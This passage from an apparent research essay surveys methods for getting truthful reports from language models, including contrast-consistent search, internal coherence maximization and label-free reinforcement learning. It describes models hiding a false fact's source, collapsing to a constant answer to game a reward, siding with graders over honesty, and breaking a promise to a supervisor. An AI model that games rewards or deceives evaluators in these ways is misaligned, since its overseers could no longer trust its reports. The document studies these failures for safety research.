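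Ren and colleagues also found that models often recognised in later self-reports that they had lied. Together with the tests on Claude, this suggests that models from 2025 or earlier did not automatically defend a lie wherever it came up. Wang and colleagues see their result as some evidence that coherent deception may not arise easily by default, but they made little effort to build a model that lied coherently.

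The interrogations were also short. A liar that contradicts itself on only one linked question in 200 would usually get through 50 questions without a contradiction, but hardly ever 1,000. None of these experiments compared thousands of linked answers from one liar, so they could easily have missed contradictions this rare. A longer test would need an honest model for comparison, because honest models contradict themselves too.

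Wang and colleagues also did not train their models to get past the questions they used to expose the lies. Sutradhar and Roger came closer in a second stage of training, where they rewarded their model for using a false fact without mentioning its source. The model then mentioned the source less often, even on kinds of tasks it had not been trained on, and kept to the false fact more often when a user pushed back. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned to hide where the fact came from without believing it any more than before.

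## Searching a trained model for its most consistent answers

Rewarding a model for its answers can teach it to hide things, as Sutradhar and Roger warned. People could instead search a trained model, without changing it, for the answers that fit together best. Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation. If the truth is the simplest consistent account in the model, the search should find it without being given any correct answers.

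### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed an early version of this search, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS trains a probe on a model's internal activity without using labels that mark answers as right or wrong.

The researchers take a yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They run the language model on both texts and record its activity at the end of each. The two recordings differ because the last word is different and because one text is true and the other is false. To remove the effect of the word, they subtract the average of all the "Yes" recordings from each "Yes" recording, and do the same for "No".

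The probe turns each recording into a probability that the text is true. Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

averaged over all the questions. The first term enforces the negation rule, that p⁺ and p⁻ sum to one. Giving 50 percent to everything would satisfy it, so the second term penalises indecision.

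| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Burns and colleagues expected this search to find the truth because they thought few other features in a language model would behave like probabilities. The topic of a text, for example, does not, because it stays the same when "Yes" becomes "No".

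They tested six language models on ten sets of questions, such as whether a film review is positive. CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly. The averages leave out one model whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten sets. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7 percent, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between asking directly and using the probe.

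Burns and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, which can lead a model to keep answering wrongly. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. CCS was still 83.8 percent accurate on that model, so the model's internal activity still separated right answers from wrong ones when its output was less reliable.

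Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ for every question leaves the CCS loss unchanged, so the loss can't distinguish the truth from its exact opposite. Burns and colleagues used whichever of the two readings was more accurate on the test questions. This choice uses only one bit of information from the correct answers, but it also means CCS could never score below 50 percent.

### Any yes/no feature can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth has no special claim to a low loss. Take any rule *h* that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. Now set

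p⁺ = *h* and p⁻ = 1 − *h*.

One probability is always 1 and the other 0, so both terms of the loss are zero for every question. The rule about letters therefore gets the same loss as answering truthfully, and so does every other yes/no rule.

A second theorem covers probes that don't reach zero. Given any probe and any other set of yes/no answers, there is a probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same loss. To construct it, replace both probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, with one minus their value on each question where the answers differ. (This requires a small correction to the loss, which otherwise slightly favours low probabilities.)

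These proofs show that the rival probes exist, but not that training will find them. CCS uses a simple probe, which can only detect features the model represents in a simple way, and a language model may have no such representation of whether a question has an even number of letters. The feature CCS finds therefore depends on which features are prominent in the model's activity.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

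Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others, then trained probes on the activity of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes were supposed to classify each review as positive or negative. They did this well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing, when the words were added. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy.

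A probe can pass the negation rule by treating "positive" as the true answer whenever the prompt ends in "Banana" and "negative" as the true answer whenever it ends in "Shed". Those answers are perfectly consistent but don't depend on the review. Detecting "Banana" alone wouldn't be enough to pass, because the word appears in both texts of a pair.

In a more realistic test, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose opinion everyone copies, and added that "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and ignored the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text.

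Another experiment implied Alice's opinion through examples instead of stating it. She sorted the example texts by topic correctly, except that she always mislabeled those about companies because she disliked capitalism. The model then saw a text she had not sorted. When the text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

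A probe that follows Alice's opinions is a small human simulator, because it reports what a particular person would believe. The model has worked out her beliefs in order to predict what she will write. Her opinions also obey the same consistency rules as true answers. If she thinks a review is positive, she doesn't think it is negative, and a careful Alice would also pass checks on more complicated combinations of statements. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect the problem to affect future methods that use more consistency rules.

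Collin Burns suggested that a model might contain only a few such features, so people could list them and pick the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there will be many, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Even with a short list, picking the right feature could be hard. One idea is to use questions that no person can answer, because a simulated person should be unsure about them while the model may be confident. But this would not work in the vault, because a person who sees the diamond on the screen is confident too.

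### How little the consistency term does

Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction in which a set of recordings varies most. They applied PCA to the difference between the two recordings in each pair. Every direction then satisfies a version of the negation rule, because if "Yes minus No" scores +3, "No minus Yes" must score −3. The rule therefore can't help choose between directions, and PCA picks the one along which the differences vary most.

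Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Emmons, based on Burns and colleagues' results, that PCA was 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS. The two methods also gave the same answers more often than their accuracy alone would predict. The consistency term thus added little to the search for truth, which was prominent in these models. Most of the success of CCS seems to come from pairing a true text with a false one, which makes truth one of the main differences between the recordings.

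### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to overcome this problem with a stronger requirement in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for answers that predict one another and obey simple logical rules. It uses the probabilities a model assigns to answers and doesn't need to read the model's internal activity.

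Suppose people have a list of claims and want to label each one true or false. To measure *mutual predictability*, they show the model every claim but one, with the current labels, and record the probability it gives to the current label of the remaining claim. They repeat this for each claim and add up the logarithms:

P(D) = sum of log P(label | claim, all the other labelled claims).

The total is high if the labels reflect one idea that the model can recognise from the examples. Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so ICM adds a logical constraint. For example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be right, and reply A can't be better than reply B if B is better than A. Let I(D) be the number of contradictions. The score is

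U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D),

where α sets how much predictability counts. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50, which gives a contradiction very little weight. One point in I(D) cancels out if the probability of a single label rises by about 2 percent.

Four claims illustrate the score: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Requiring exactly one claim in each pair to be true leaves four of the 16 possible labelings. Two of these are hard to predict because they favour honest behaviour in one pair and dishonest behaviour in the other. The other two are the expected labels and their exact opposite. The expected labels score higher because the model has learned what "harmless" means, and this knowledge serves as an anchor.

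Trying every set of labels would take far too long for a real list, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few claims, typically eight, at random and fix any contradictions.
2. Choose another claim, which may already have a label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, try the consistent ways of labelling both claims and choose the one with the best score.
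5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, usually reject the change, and do so more often as the search goes on.

Occasionally accepting a worse score helps the search escape a poor early choice. Once the search ends, the labels can serve as examples in a prompt or as data for further training.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama models. The tasks were to recognise correct answers to questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), to recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and to guess which of two blog posts a man had written.

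| Task | CCS | ICM | With reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | Not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The reference labels were the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each came from one person. On Alpaca, ICM did better than the human labels when judged by the majority opinion of four people.

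People know the answers on most of these tasks, so a method that found what a well-informed person would say would do as well as one that found the truth. On the gender task, however, five people were right only about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for ICM, so ICM found something that those people did not know. Their labels were perfectly consistent even though many were wrong. They never called post A more likely to be a man's than post B and then said the reverse.

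ICM failed when Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked the model only which of two poems was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Preferring poems with the word "sun" is perfectly consistent and simple to describe, but the model does not associate it with good poetry, and ICM can find only ideas that the model already connects with the question. For ICM to find honest answers about the vault, the model would have to connect "the diamond is still there" more strongly with the diamond's actual presence than with what the screen shows.

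### What the logical constraint contributes

Wen and colleagues also ran ICM without its logical constraint. The results were only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every claim the same label, so the constraint was essential there. They concluded that the constraint mainly prevents this kind of collapse, and that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's success.

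Later work casts doubt on the second conclusion. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested parts of ICM separately, without measuring mutual predictability. They found that much of the improvement came from showing the model some examples of the task, even with random labels. They report that this alone closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, using one randomly labelled example came within a percentage point of using correctly labelled ones. Random labels carry no information about the truth, so they must help in some other way, perhaps by showing the model what kind of answer to give.

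Two parts of ICM, repetition and enforcing consistency, added most of the remaining improvement. In repetition, the model's answers from one round become the examples for the next. To enforce consistency, Shrivastava and colleagues kept the solution in which the model was more confident when two incompatible solutions both looked right. On Alpaca and GSM8K, training on the model's first answers after this correction almost matched training on correct labels.

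Logic can therefore be quite useful, but only if the model is already more confident in the right answer. If it were more confident in the wrong answer, the same rule would discard the right one. In a comment on *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, the online announcement of ICM, a researcher who supervised follow-up work wrote that they were now "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing".

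The high score on TruthfulQA may be partly due to a flaw in the constraint. Each question comes with several proposed answers, and the constraint grouped them using the answer key, which a genuine consistency check can't use. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the constraint required several of the wrong answers to be all true or all false. Those answers name different cities, so they can't all be true, and a model could reject them without knowing the right city.

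Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM's results, even with settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65 percent and fell to about 60. Someone without the correct answers would not have known when to stop the search.

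Adding more questions did not solve the problem either. With over ten times as many examples, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods improved less, and in most cases not at all, and some fell to between 50 and 55 percent. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself on these larger sets, but the results are still evidence against the hope that a search will find the truth once it has enough answers to compare.

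### The shortest description, according to the model

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability according to the model:

coherence = log₂ P(first answer) + log₂ P(second answer, given the first) + …

The negative of this is the number of bits needed to describe the answers in a code based on the model's predictions. A set of 100 answers takes about 15 bits if the model gives each one a 90 percent chance given the earlier ones, and 100 bits if it gives each a 50 percent chance. The most coherent answers are therefore those with the shortest description. ICM uses a closely related objective, in which each answer's probability depends on all the others, not just the earlier ones.

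This closely resembles the premise that the truth is the simplest account that passes the checks, except that the model's own expectations determine what counts as simple. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues proved that preferring short descriptions gives the best guarantee of accuracy, in a certain worst-case sense, when those expectations are as close as possible to the process that produces the right answers. The guarantee also assumes some correct labels to learn from. The researchers conclude that the useful signal was already in the model from its original training.

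A model trained on people's writing is good at predicting what people write. The answers with the shortest description will often be true on topics where people usually know the truth. But when people are systematically wrong, a false answer may be more predictable than the true one, and the theory gives no reason to expect coherence to correct it.

### When something other than truth stands out

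CCS and ICM did well on tests where truth was usually the most prominent feature that fitted the question, the examples contained similar numbers of true and false claims, and every question had an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time and tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama models. They did not test ICM, but they included the method of repeatedly reusing a model's answers as examples, which takes less compute than ICM and had produced labels of similar accuracy.

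In one test, the methods had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The prompt also attributed one of the two answers, picked at random, to a professor. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, changing the punctuation of one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did more harm because it was more prominent in the model, which fits the results with Alice.

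The methods failed more clearly on political statements. Each statement had one label for whether it was factually correct and an unrelated label for whether it was left-wing or right-wing. Every method correctly matched the political labels when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing. But when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except combinations of many PCA probes still matched the political labels better than the factual ones.

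The same combinations did not solve a similar problem with online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, these and most other methods identified toxic comments about as well as explicit ones, or better. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a way to stop CCS from picking up distracting features, but Canavan and colleagues found that it made no appreciable difference when they added the professor's opinion.

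Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as claims about what the law should be. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. They measured this with a score that is 50 percent when a method's ratings are spread out in the same way for both kinds of claim, and approaches 100 percent when its ratings of the political claims are all close to the middle. No unsupervised method reached 60 percent. In their later summary, they add that the method of reusing answers marked all the politically liberal claims as correct. A search for coherence would be expected to find these labels, because they are easy to predict from one another.

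Another test used lists of computer commands, some of which secretly installed malicious software. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe, as they probably would be in practice, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75 at ranking safe lists above malicious ones (guessing scores 0.5). A probe trained on correct answers to easy questions about which of two numbers is greater scored 0.87 on the larger Llama model, but only 0.67 on the smaller one. These easy questions are anchors, though they have little to do with malicious commands, and how much they help seems to depend on the model.

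Canavan and colleagues could measure all these failures because they had the correct answers. People would use these methods mainly on questions they don't have answers to, such as whether an AI is breaking the law in ways they would not notice. A probe that had learned to follow a professor's opinion, or what the vault's camera shows, could pass every test people had run on easier questions and then fail on these without anyone noticing.

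## What models learn when consistency is rewarded

Training a model to be consistent can teach it new ways to pass the checks, whereas a search for consistent answers doesn't change the model and can only find ideas already in it. Such training directly tests the fourth premise, that training finds the simplest account that passes.

### Agreeing with the majority

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. For mathematics problems, the reward usually depends on an answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the key with the model's own most common answer. The method samples 64 answers to a problem, then gives a reward of 1 to those that match the most common answer and 0 to the rest.

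Researchers trained models on the problems from several tests, without the answers. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1 to 54.9 percent, although its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it did nearly as well as a model trained with the answer key.

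The method worked even though the most common answer was often wrong. Early in training on the AIME problems, that answer was correct only 37 percent of the time, but 92 percent of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a problem. The most common answer is wrong and appears 17 times, the right answer appears five times, and the other 78 answers are wrong in various ways. The method wrongly rewards the 17 and fails to reward the five, but it correctly gives the other 78 no reward.

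This protection disappears when a question has only two possible answers. If most of the 100 answers to "Is the diamond still there?" are wrong, every wrong answer earns a reward and every right answer earns nothing, so all 100 rewards are wrong.

The gains are also weaker evidence than they seem that the majority answers are true. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. It never learned to solve those problems, yet its accuracy on two other sets of problems went up. They cite earlier work that attributes the early gains from this kind of training to learning the right format for answers.

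Answer lengths fit this explanation. In experiments by Zuo and colleagues, a smaller model's accuracy on the easiest of the 500 problems rose from 25.9 to 71.2 percent, while its average answer shrank from 2,339 to 624 tokens. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so a model that learned to reach its answer before the limit would have scored better without getting better at mathematics. On the hardest problems, where knowledge probably mattered more, accuracy rose only from 22.3 to 39.2 percent.

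### Answering "1" to everything

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with nearly the same reward, but for longer and on more problems. When they trained it on about 17,000 difficult problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose as fast as it did when they trained with an answer key. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about three quarters of what training with the key eventually achieved, and then fell sharply.

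The reward jumped just as the accuracy fell. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with a few incoherent words followed by "1". A model that gives the same answer every time earns the highest possible reward, whatever the question.

He and colleagues explain the path to this point. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that match the majority. If each round of training ran to completion, it would change the odds as follows:

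new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β),

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. If e^(1/β) is 2, an answer that starts at 40 percent rises to 57 percent, then 73, then 84. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. Whether the answer is correct appears nowhere in the formula, so a wrong majority grows just as fast as a right one.

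In one experiment, a model was trained on single problems with its own confidence as the reward. In 22 of 25 cases, training raised the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

They also compared five rewards that need no answer key, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per word made the model repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to fail, but even with the most stable settings the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

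In one sense, the collapse supports the fourth premise, because the model learned to answer "1" to everything, which is about the simplest way to pass this check. The third premise fails here, because the truth is far from the simplest account that passes. But the model got better at mathematics for several hundred steps before it collapsed, so what a model learns depends on when training stops as well as on which account is simplest.

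### Delaying the collapse

Several changes prevented the collapse for as long as the experiments ran.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Stop training when accuracy peaks on a small set with known answers (Shafayat and colleagues) | Accuracy on other tests stays near its peak |
| Use the original model's majority answers throughout (Shafayat and colleagues) | Training is much more stable and about as accurate |
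| Train on the easiest third of the problems (Shafayat and colleagues) | No collapse in three passes through the problems |
| Train on 128 problems or fewer (He and colleagues) | No collapse in 600 steps |

Stopping early requires a few anchors. Shafayat and colleagues used 1 percent of the problems to decide when to stop. For questions about the vault, people would have to hope that accuracy peaks at the same time on the questions they can check and the ones they can't. Accuracy peaked at about the same time on three mathematics tests, but those tests were very similar.

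The second change removes the feedback between the model and its reward, so if the model drifts towards "1", the labels don't drift with it. But fixed labels also keep the original model's mistakes, and training teaches the model to repeat them.

Small or easy sets of problems seem to work because the model soon gives consistent answers to nearly all of them. The rewards are then almost all the same, so further training changes the model little. This makes the method safer, but it doesn't make the majority answer any more truthful.

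Other attempts only slowed the collapse. *M-GRPO* (2025) found that sampling more answers per question kept training stable for a while, but in some tests by He and colleagues, sampling more answers made the collapse come sooner. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports more stable training when the reward comes from a second version of the data or from something other than the current model. The second version can be a paraphrase of each question, but a model that answers "1" to everything will also answer "1" to the paraphrase, so this check alone does not rule out the collapsed policy.

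A check that requires different answers would rule out answering "1" every time. For example, people could ask for the number of apples in a basket and then for the number after someone adds one more. The simplest way to pass would then have to be more complicated than always answering "1", but the answers would not have to be true. The logical constraint in the label-free searches similarly stopped the search from giving every claim the same label.

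### Keeping other answers alive

Another remedy is exploration, which means rewarding a model for continuing to give varied answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how strong this reward has to be. In the simplest case, a model chooses among *n* answers, and its reward is the chance that another sample agrees. A second force of strength *c* pulls it towards giving all answers equally often.

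With ten answers, the model always settles on one of them if *c* is below 1/*n* = 0.1. If *c* is above *n* / (4(*n* − 1)) ≈ 0.28, it always ends up giving all ten equally often. Between these values, the outcome depends on where it starts. If one answer starts with a share *M* below one half and the others are equally common, exploration prevents the collapse only when

*c* > *n* / (*n* − 1) × *M* × (1 − *M*).

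The threshold is about 0.23 for a leading answer that starts at 30 percent. It rises as that answer's percentage increases, so exploration works best early.

None of these settings corrects a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang proved that exploration that treats all answers alike keeps them in the same order. If a false answer starts at 30 percent and the true one at 20, the false one stays ahead however strong the exploration is. Exploration can keep the true answer among the samples, where another method might select it. In a test on real mathematics problems, exploration raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right, but a single answer was right less often than after ordinary majority training.

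*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes in each round, and how an outside check, using a tool to verify answers, can stop this. He and colleagues had a model judge its own solutions to a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Around step 200 the judgements became less accurate, as the model found wrong answers that it judged correct. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model continued to improve.

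The puzzle is hard to solve but easy to check, because anyone can do the sum and see whether it reaches the target. There is no such test for a claim that the diamond is still in the vault, at least when someone may have tampered with the camera.

### Consistent forecasters

Consistency is a much better sign of accuracy when nobody is training for it. For instance, when Fluri and colleagues made Leela Chess Zero stronger by letting it search eight times as many positions, the number of inconsistencies they found fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. They also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both weak forecasters by current standards, sometimes predicted that a sporting record would be worse in a later year than in an earlier one, which is impossible.

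Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters' consistency with their accuracy on questions whose outcomes were known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of

(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and giving 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. Some of the consistency checks had a strong correlation with this score. The best included checks on conditional probabilities, such as

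P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

Combining several checks seemed to strengthen the correlation. But the Brier score can also reflect when a model's training data end, not just its skill. A model with later data may know more about the events in question, so a weaker model can sometimes score better than a stronger one.

Consistency and accuracy are correlated because understanding causes both. A forecaster who understands an election will tend to give accurate probabilities, and those probabilities will tend to fit together because they come from one good picture of the election. Among forecasters that nobody has trained to be consistent, picking the most consistent is therefore a reasonable way to find one that understands the subject.

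Making a forecaster more consistent does not give it that understanding. Suppose it gives an event a 50 percent chance of happening and a 60 percent chance of not happening. Many pairs of forecasts would remove the inconsistency, and the table shows the total squared error for three of them.

| Forecasts for the event and its opposite | Error if the event happens | Error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
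| 50% and 60% (original) | 0.610 | 0.410 |
| 45% and 55% | 0.605 | 0.405 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.720 | 0.320 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.020 | 1.620 |

The smallest correction, to 45 and 55 percent, reduces the total error whatever happens, but only by 0.005. That amount depends on the size of the inconsistency, not on what the forecaster knows. The other two corrections could make the forecasts much better or much worse, yet all three are equally consistent and so earn the same consistency reward.

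A forecaster could be perfectly consistent by treating all events as unrelated coin tosses. It would assign a 50 percent probability to each event and 25 percent to any two happening together, which satisfies the negation rule and the rule for conditional probabilities.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a preliminary study from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, found the same asymmetry when it trained models on one measure of good reasoning and tested them on others. Training on forecast accuracy also made forecasts more consistent, but training on consistency or any of the other measures did not make them more accurate. The models in one of its comparisons had Brier scores between 0.20 and 0.27, so the coin-tossing forecaster, at 0.25, would have beaten the worst of them.

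In the same study, more consistent models, meaning those whose answers another model could predict from their answers to other questions, also tended to rank higher in a public contest decided by user votes. This is weaker evidence than the forecasts, because users may vote for a pleasant answer over a true one. Consistency can therefore help a person choose between reporters, but training a reporter to be consistent can still produce a bad one, because the training also rewards untruthful ways of making answers fit together.

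### Whether more varied checks favour honesty

The simplest false policies fail once the checks are more varied. A model that answers "1" to everything can't pass a check that requires two different answers, and the coin-tossing forecaster would fail if people included a few events whose outcomes they knew. The more kinds of check there are, the less useful it is to learn a separate trick for each.

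*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model published online, explores what replaces these tricks. Suppose training has 1,000 rounds, divided equally among 100 kinds of check. A trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward in ten rounds, while a method that works on every kind can earn one in all 1,000. The general method can win even if the model being trained seldom uses it at first. In the toy model, the rarer the general method is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to win.

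The general method in *Physics of RL* is reward-seeking, where the model works out what will earn a reward and does that. Honest reporting is also general, since a direct translator uses the same dictionary for every question. Varied checks should therefore favour both methods over narrow tricks, but variety alone does not favour one over the other. Reward-seeking has the advantage wherever a check contains a mistake, because it gives the best-scoring answer, and more checks are likely to contain more mistakes.

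A formula from evolutionary biology called the Price equation makes this more exact. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to the training of language models. In its simplest form, it is

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait and the reward / average reward.

Selection favors whichever answers pass the checks more often, regardless of why people chose those checks. Suppose half of a model's answers are honest. If honest answers pass 80 percent of the time and dishonest ones 60 percent, one round of selection raises the honest share from 50 to 57 percent. If the model instead predicts what graders will accept well enough that its dishonest answers pass 90 percent of the time, the honest share falls to 47 percent.

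The study tested the idea on a very small system, in which the reward depended only on the quality of each action. A second trait did not affect the reward but tended to occur with quality. This trait became more common during training, but became rarer when the researchers reversed the correlation. Honesty could spread this way if it usually goes with passing the checks, and so could skill at predicting the graders. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, so if a model never reports honestly to begin with, training would have no honest reports to reward.

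### Testing what a model is following

An honest model and one that seeks reward behave identically when the grader rewards honesty. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, as in the experiments with false facts. One copy learned that the grader rewards one style of code while users prefer another, and the second copy learned the reverse. They then measured

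grader gap = how often the model uses a style when it believes the grader rewards it − how often it does so when it believes the users prefer it.

Suppose a model uses a style 70 percent of the time in the first case and 30 percent in the second. The 40-point gap means the model tends to side with the grader. Testing a single copy would not be enough, because merely mentioning a style in the documents might make the model use it more often. Both copies therefore read about both styles.

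The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, one each to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On a test with short programming tasks, each model's largest gap favoured the party it was trained to please. The researchers also tested a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

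*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports results for several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, while their preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed much less. This trend is an average over 14 coding tests, and it was stronger on some than on others.

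Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and it then turned out that the task could not be finished without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
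| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The copies that did not believe the grader rewarded honesty show that training had mainly made the model more responsive to the grader. Testing only the copies that did believe this would have suggested that training had made the model more honest, since they broke fewer promises afterward.

The run that produced these results rewarded o3 for doing tasks well, not for passing consistency checks, and the tests were about code and promises rather than reporting what a model had worked out. The versions also had no safety training, so they may differ from the model that OpenAI released. But the experiment shows that long training on rewards can teach a model to follow its grader, as a check-passing simulator does. Højmark and colleagues doubt that adding more kinds of training tasks would fix this, because a model that predicts the grader correctly would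 also earn high rewards on the new tasks.

The same method might help to test a reporter. People could train one copy to believe that evaluators find a story about tampering suspicious, and another to believe that they find it convincing. A direct translator should give both sets of evaluators the same answers about the vault, while a simulator should change its answers. People would not need to know whether anyone had taken the diamond, but they would have to make sure that the documents changed only the reporter's beliefs about evaluators, not the predictor's beliefs about tampering.

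### Evidence that training can favour honesty

Some results are more encouraging. Harris and colleagues point out that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and that strong models trained on a weaker model's answers correct some of its mistakes. If a strong model already represents the truth clearly, the truth may be simpler for it to learn than the weaker model's scattered errors. But the strong models also copied some of the mistakes, and Harris and colleagues expect this mainly when the mistakes follow a pattern. Mistakes that come from believing whatever the camera shows do follow a pattern.

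OpenAI's experiments with confessions support the view that honesty can be the easiest thing to learn. In those experiments, however, the judge could often confirm an admission by looking at the model's work, which isn't possible with consistency checks. If the diamond is gone but the screen still shows it, a reporter that honestly says it is gone may appear to be wrong.

OpenAI researchers have also rewarded good behaviour more broadly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, they mixed a small number of realistic conversations into a model's usual reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and admitting uncertainty. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, which covered behaviours such as deception, flattery and cheating for reward. Training on health conversations alone improved results in other areas,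 and the good behaviour was harder to remove with hostile prompts or further training.

This suggests that honesty can spread from cases where people reward it to cases where they don't. It would help a great deal if a reporter trained on anchors became honest about everything else. But each of the 53 tests has a grader too, and the late version of o3 shows that a model can do well on a test of honesty when it believes honesty earns a reward. The evidence would be stronger if the model also did well when it believed the grader preferred something other than honesty.

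Harris and colleagues instead accept that models learn what their evaluators reward. During training, they tell the model how good the evaluator is. When they use the model, they tell it that the evaluator is much better than any in training.

In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* measured how much the evaluator liked agreement. *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. Because the prompt stated its value each time, the model could learn to correct the user when *s* was below 1 and agree when it was above 1. Without that information, both responses would earn the same reward on average if the values of *s* were evenly spread.

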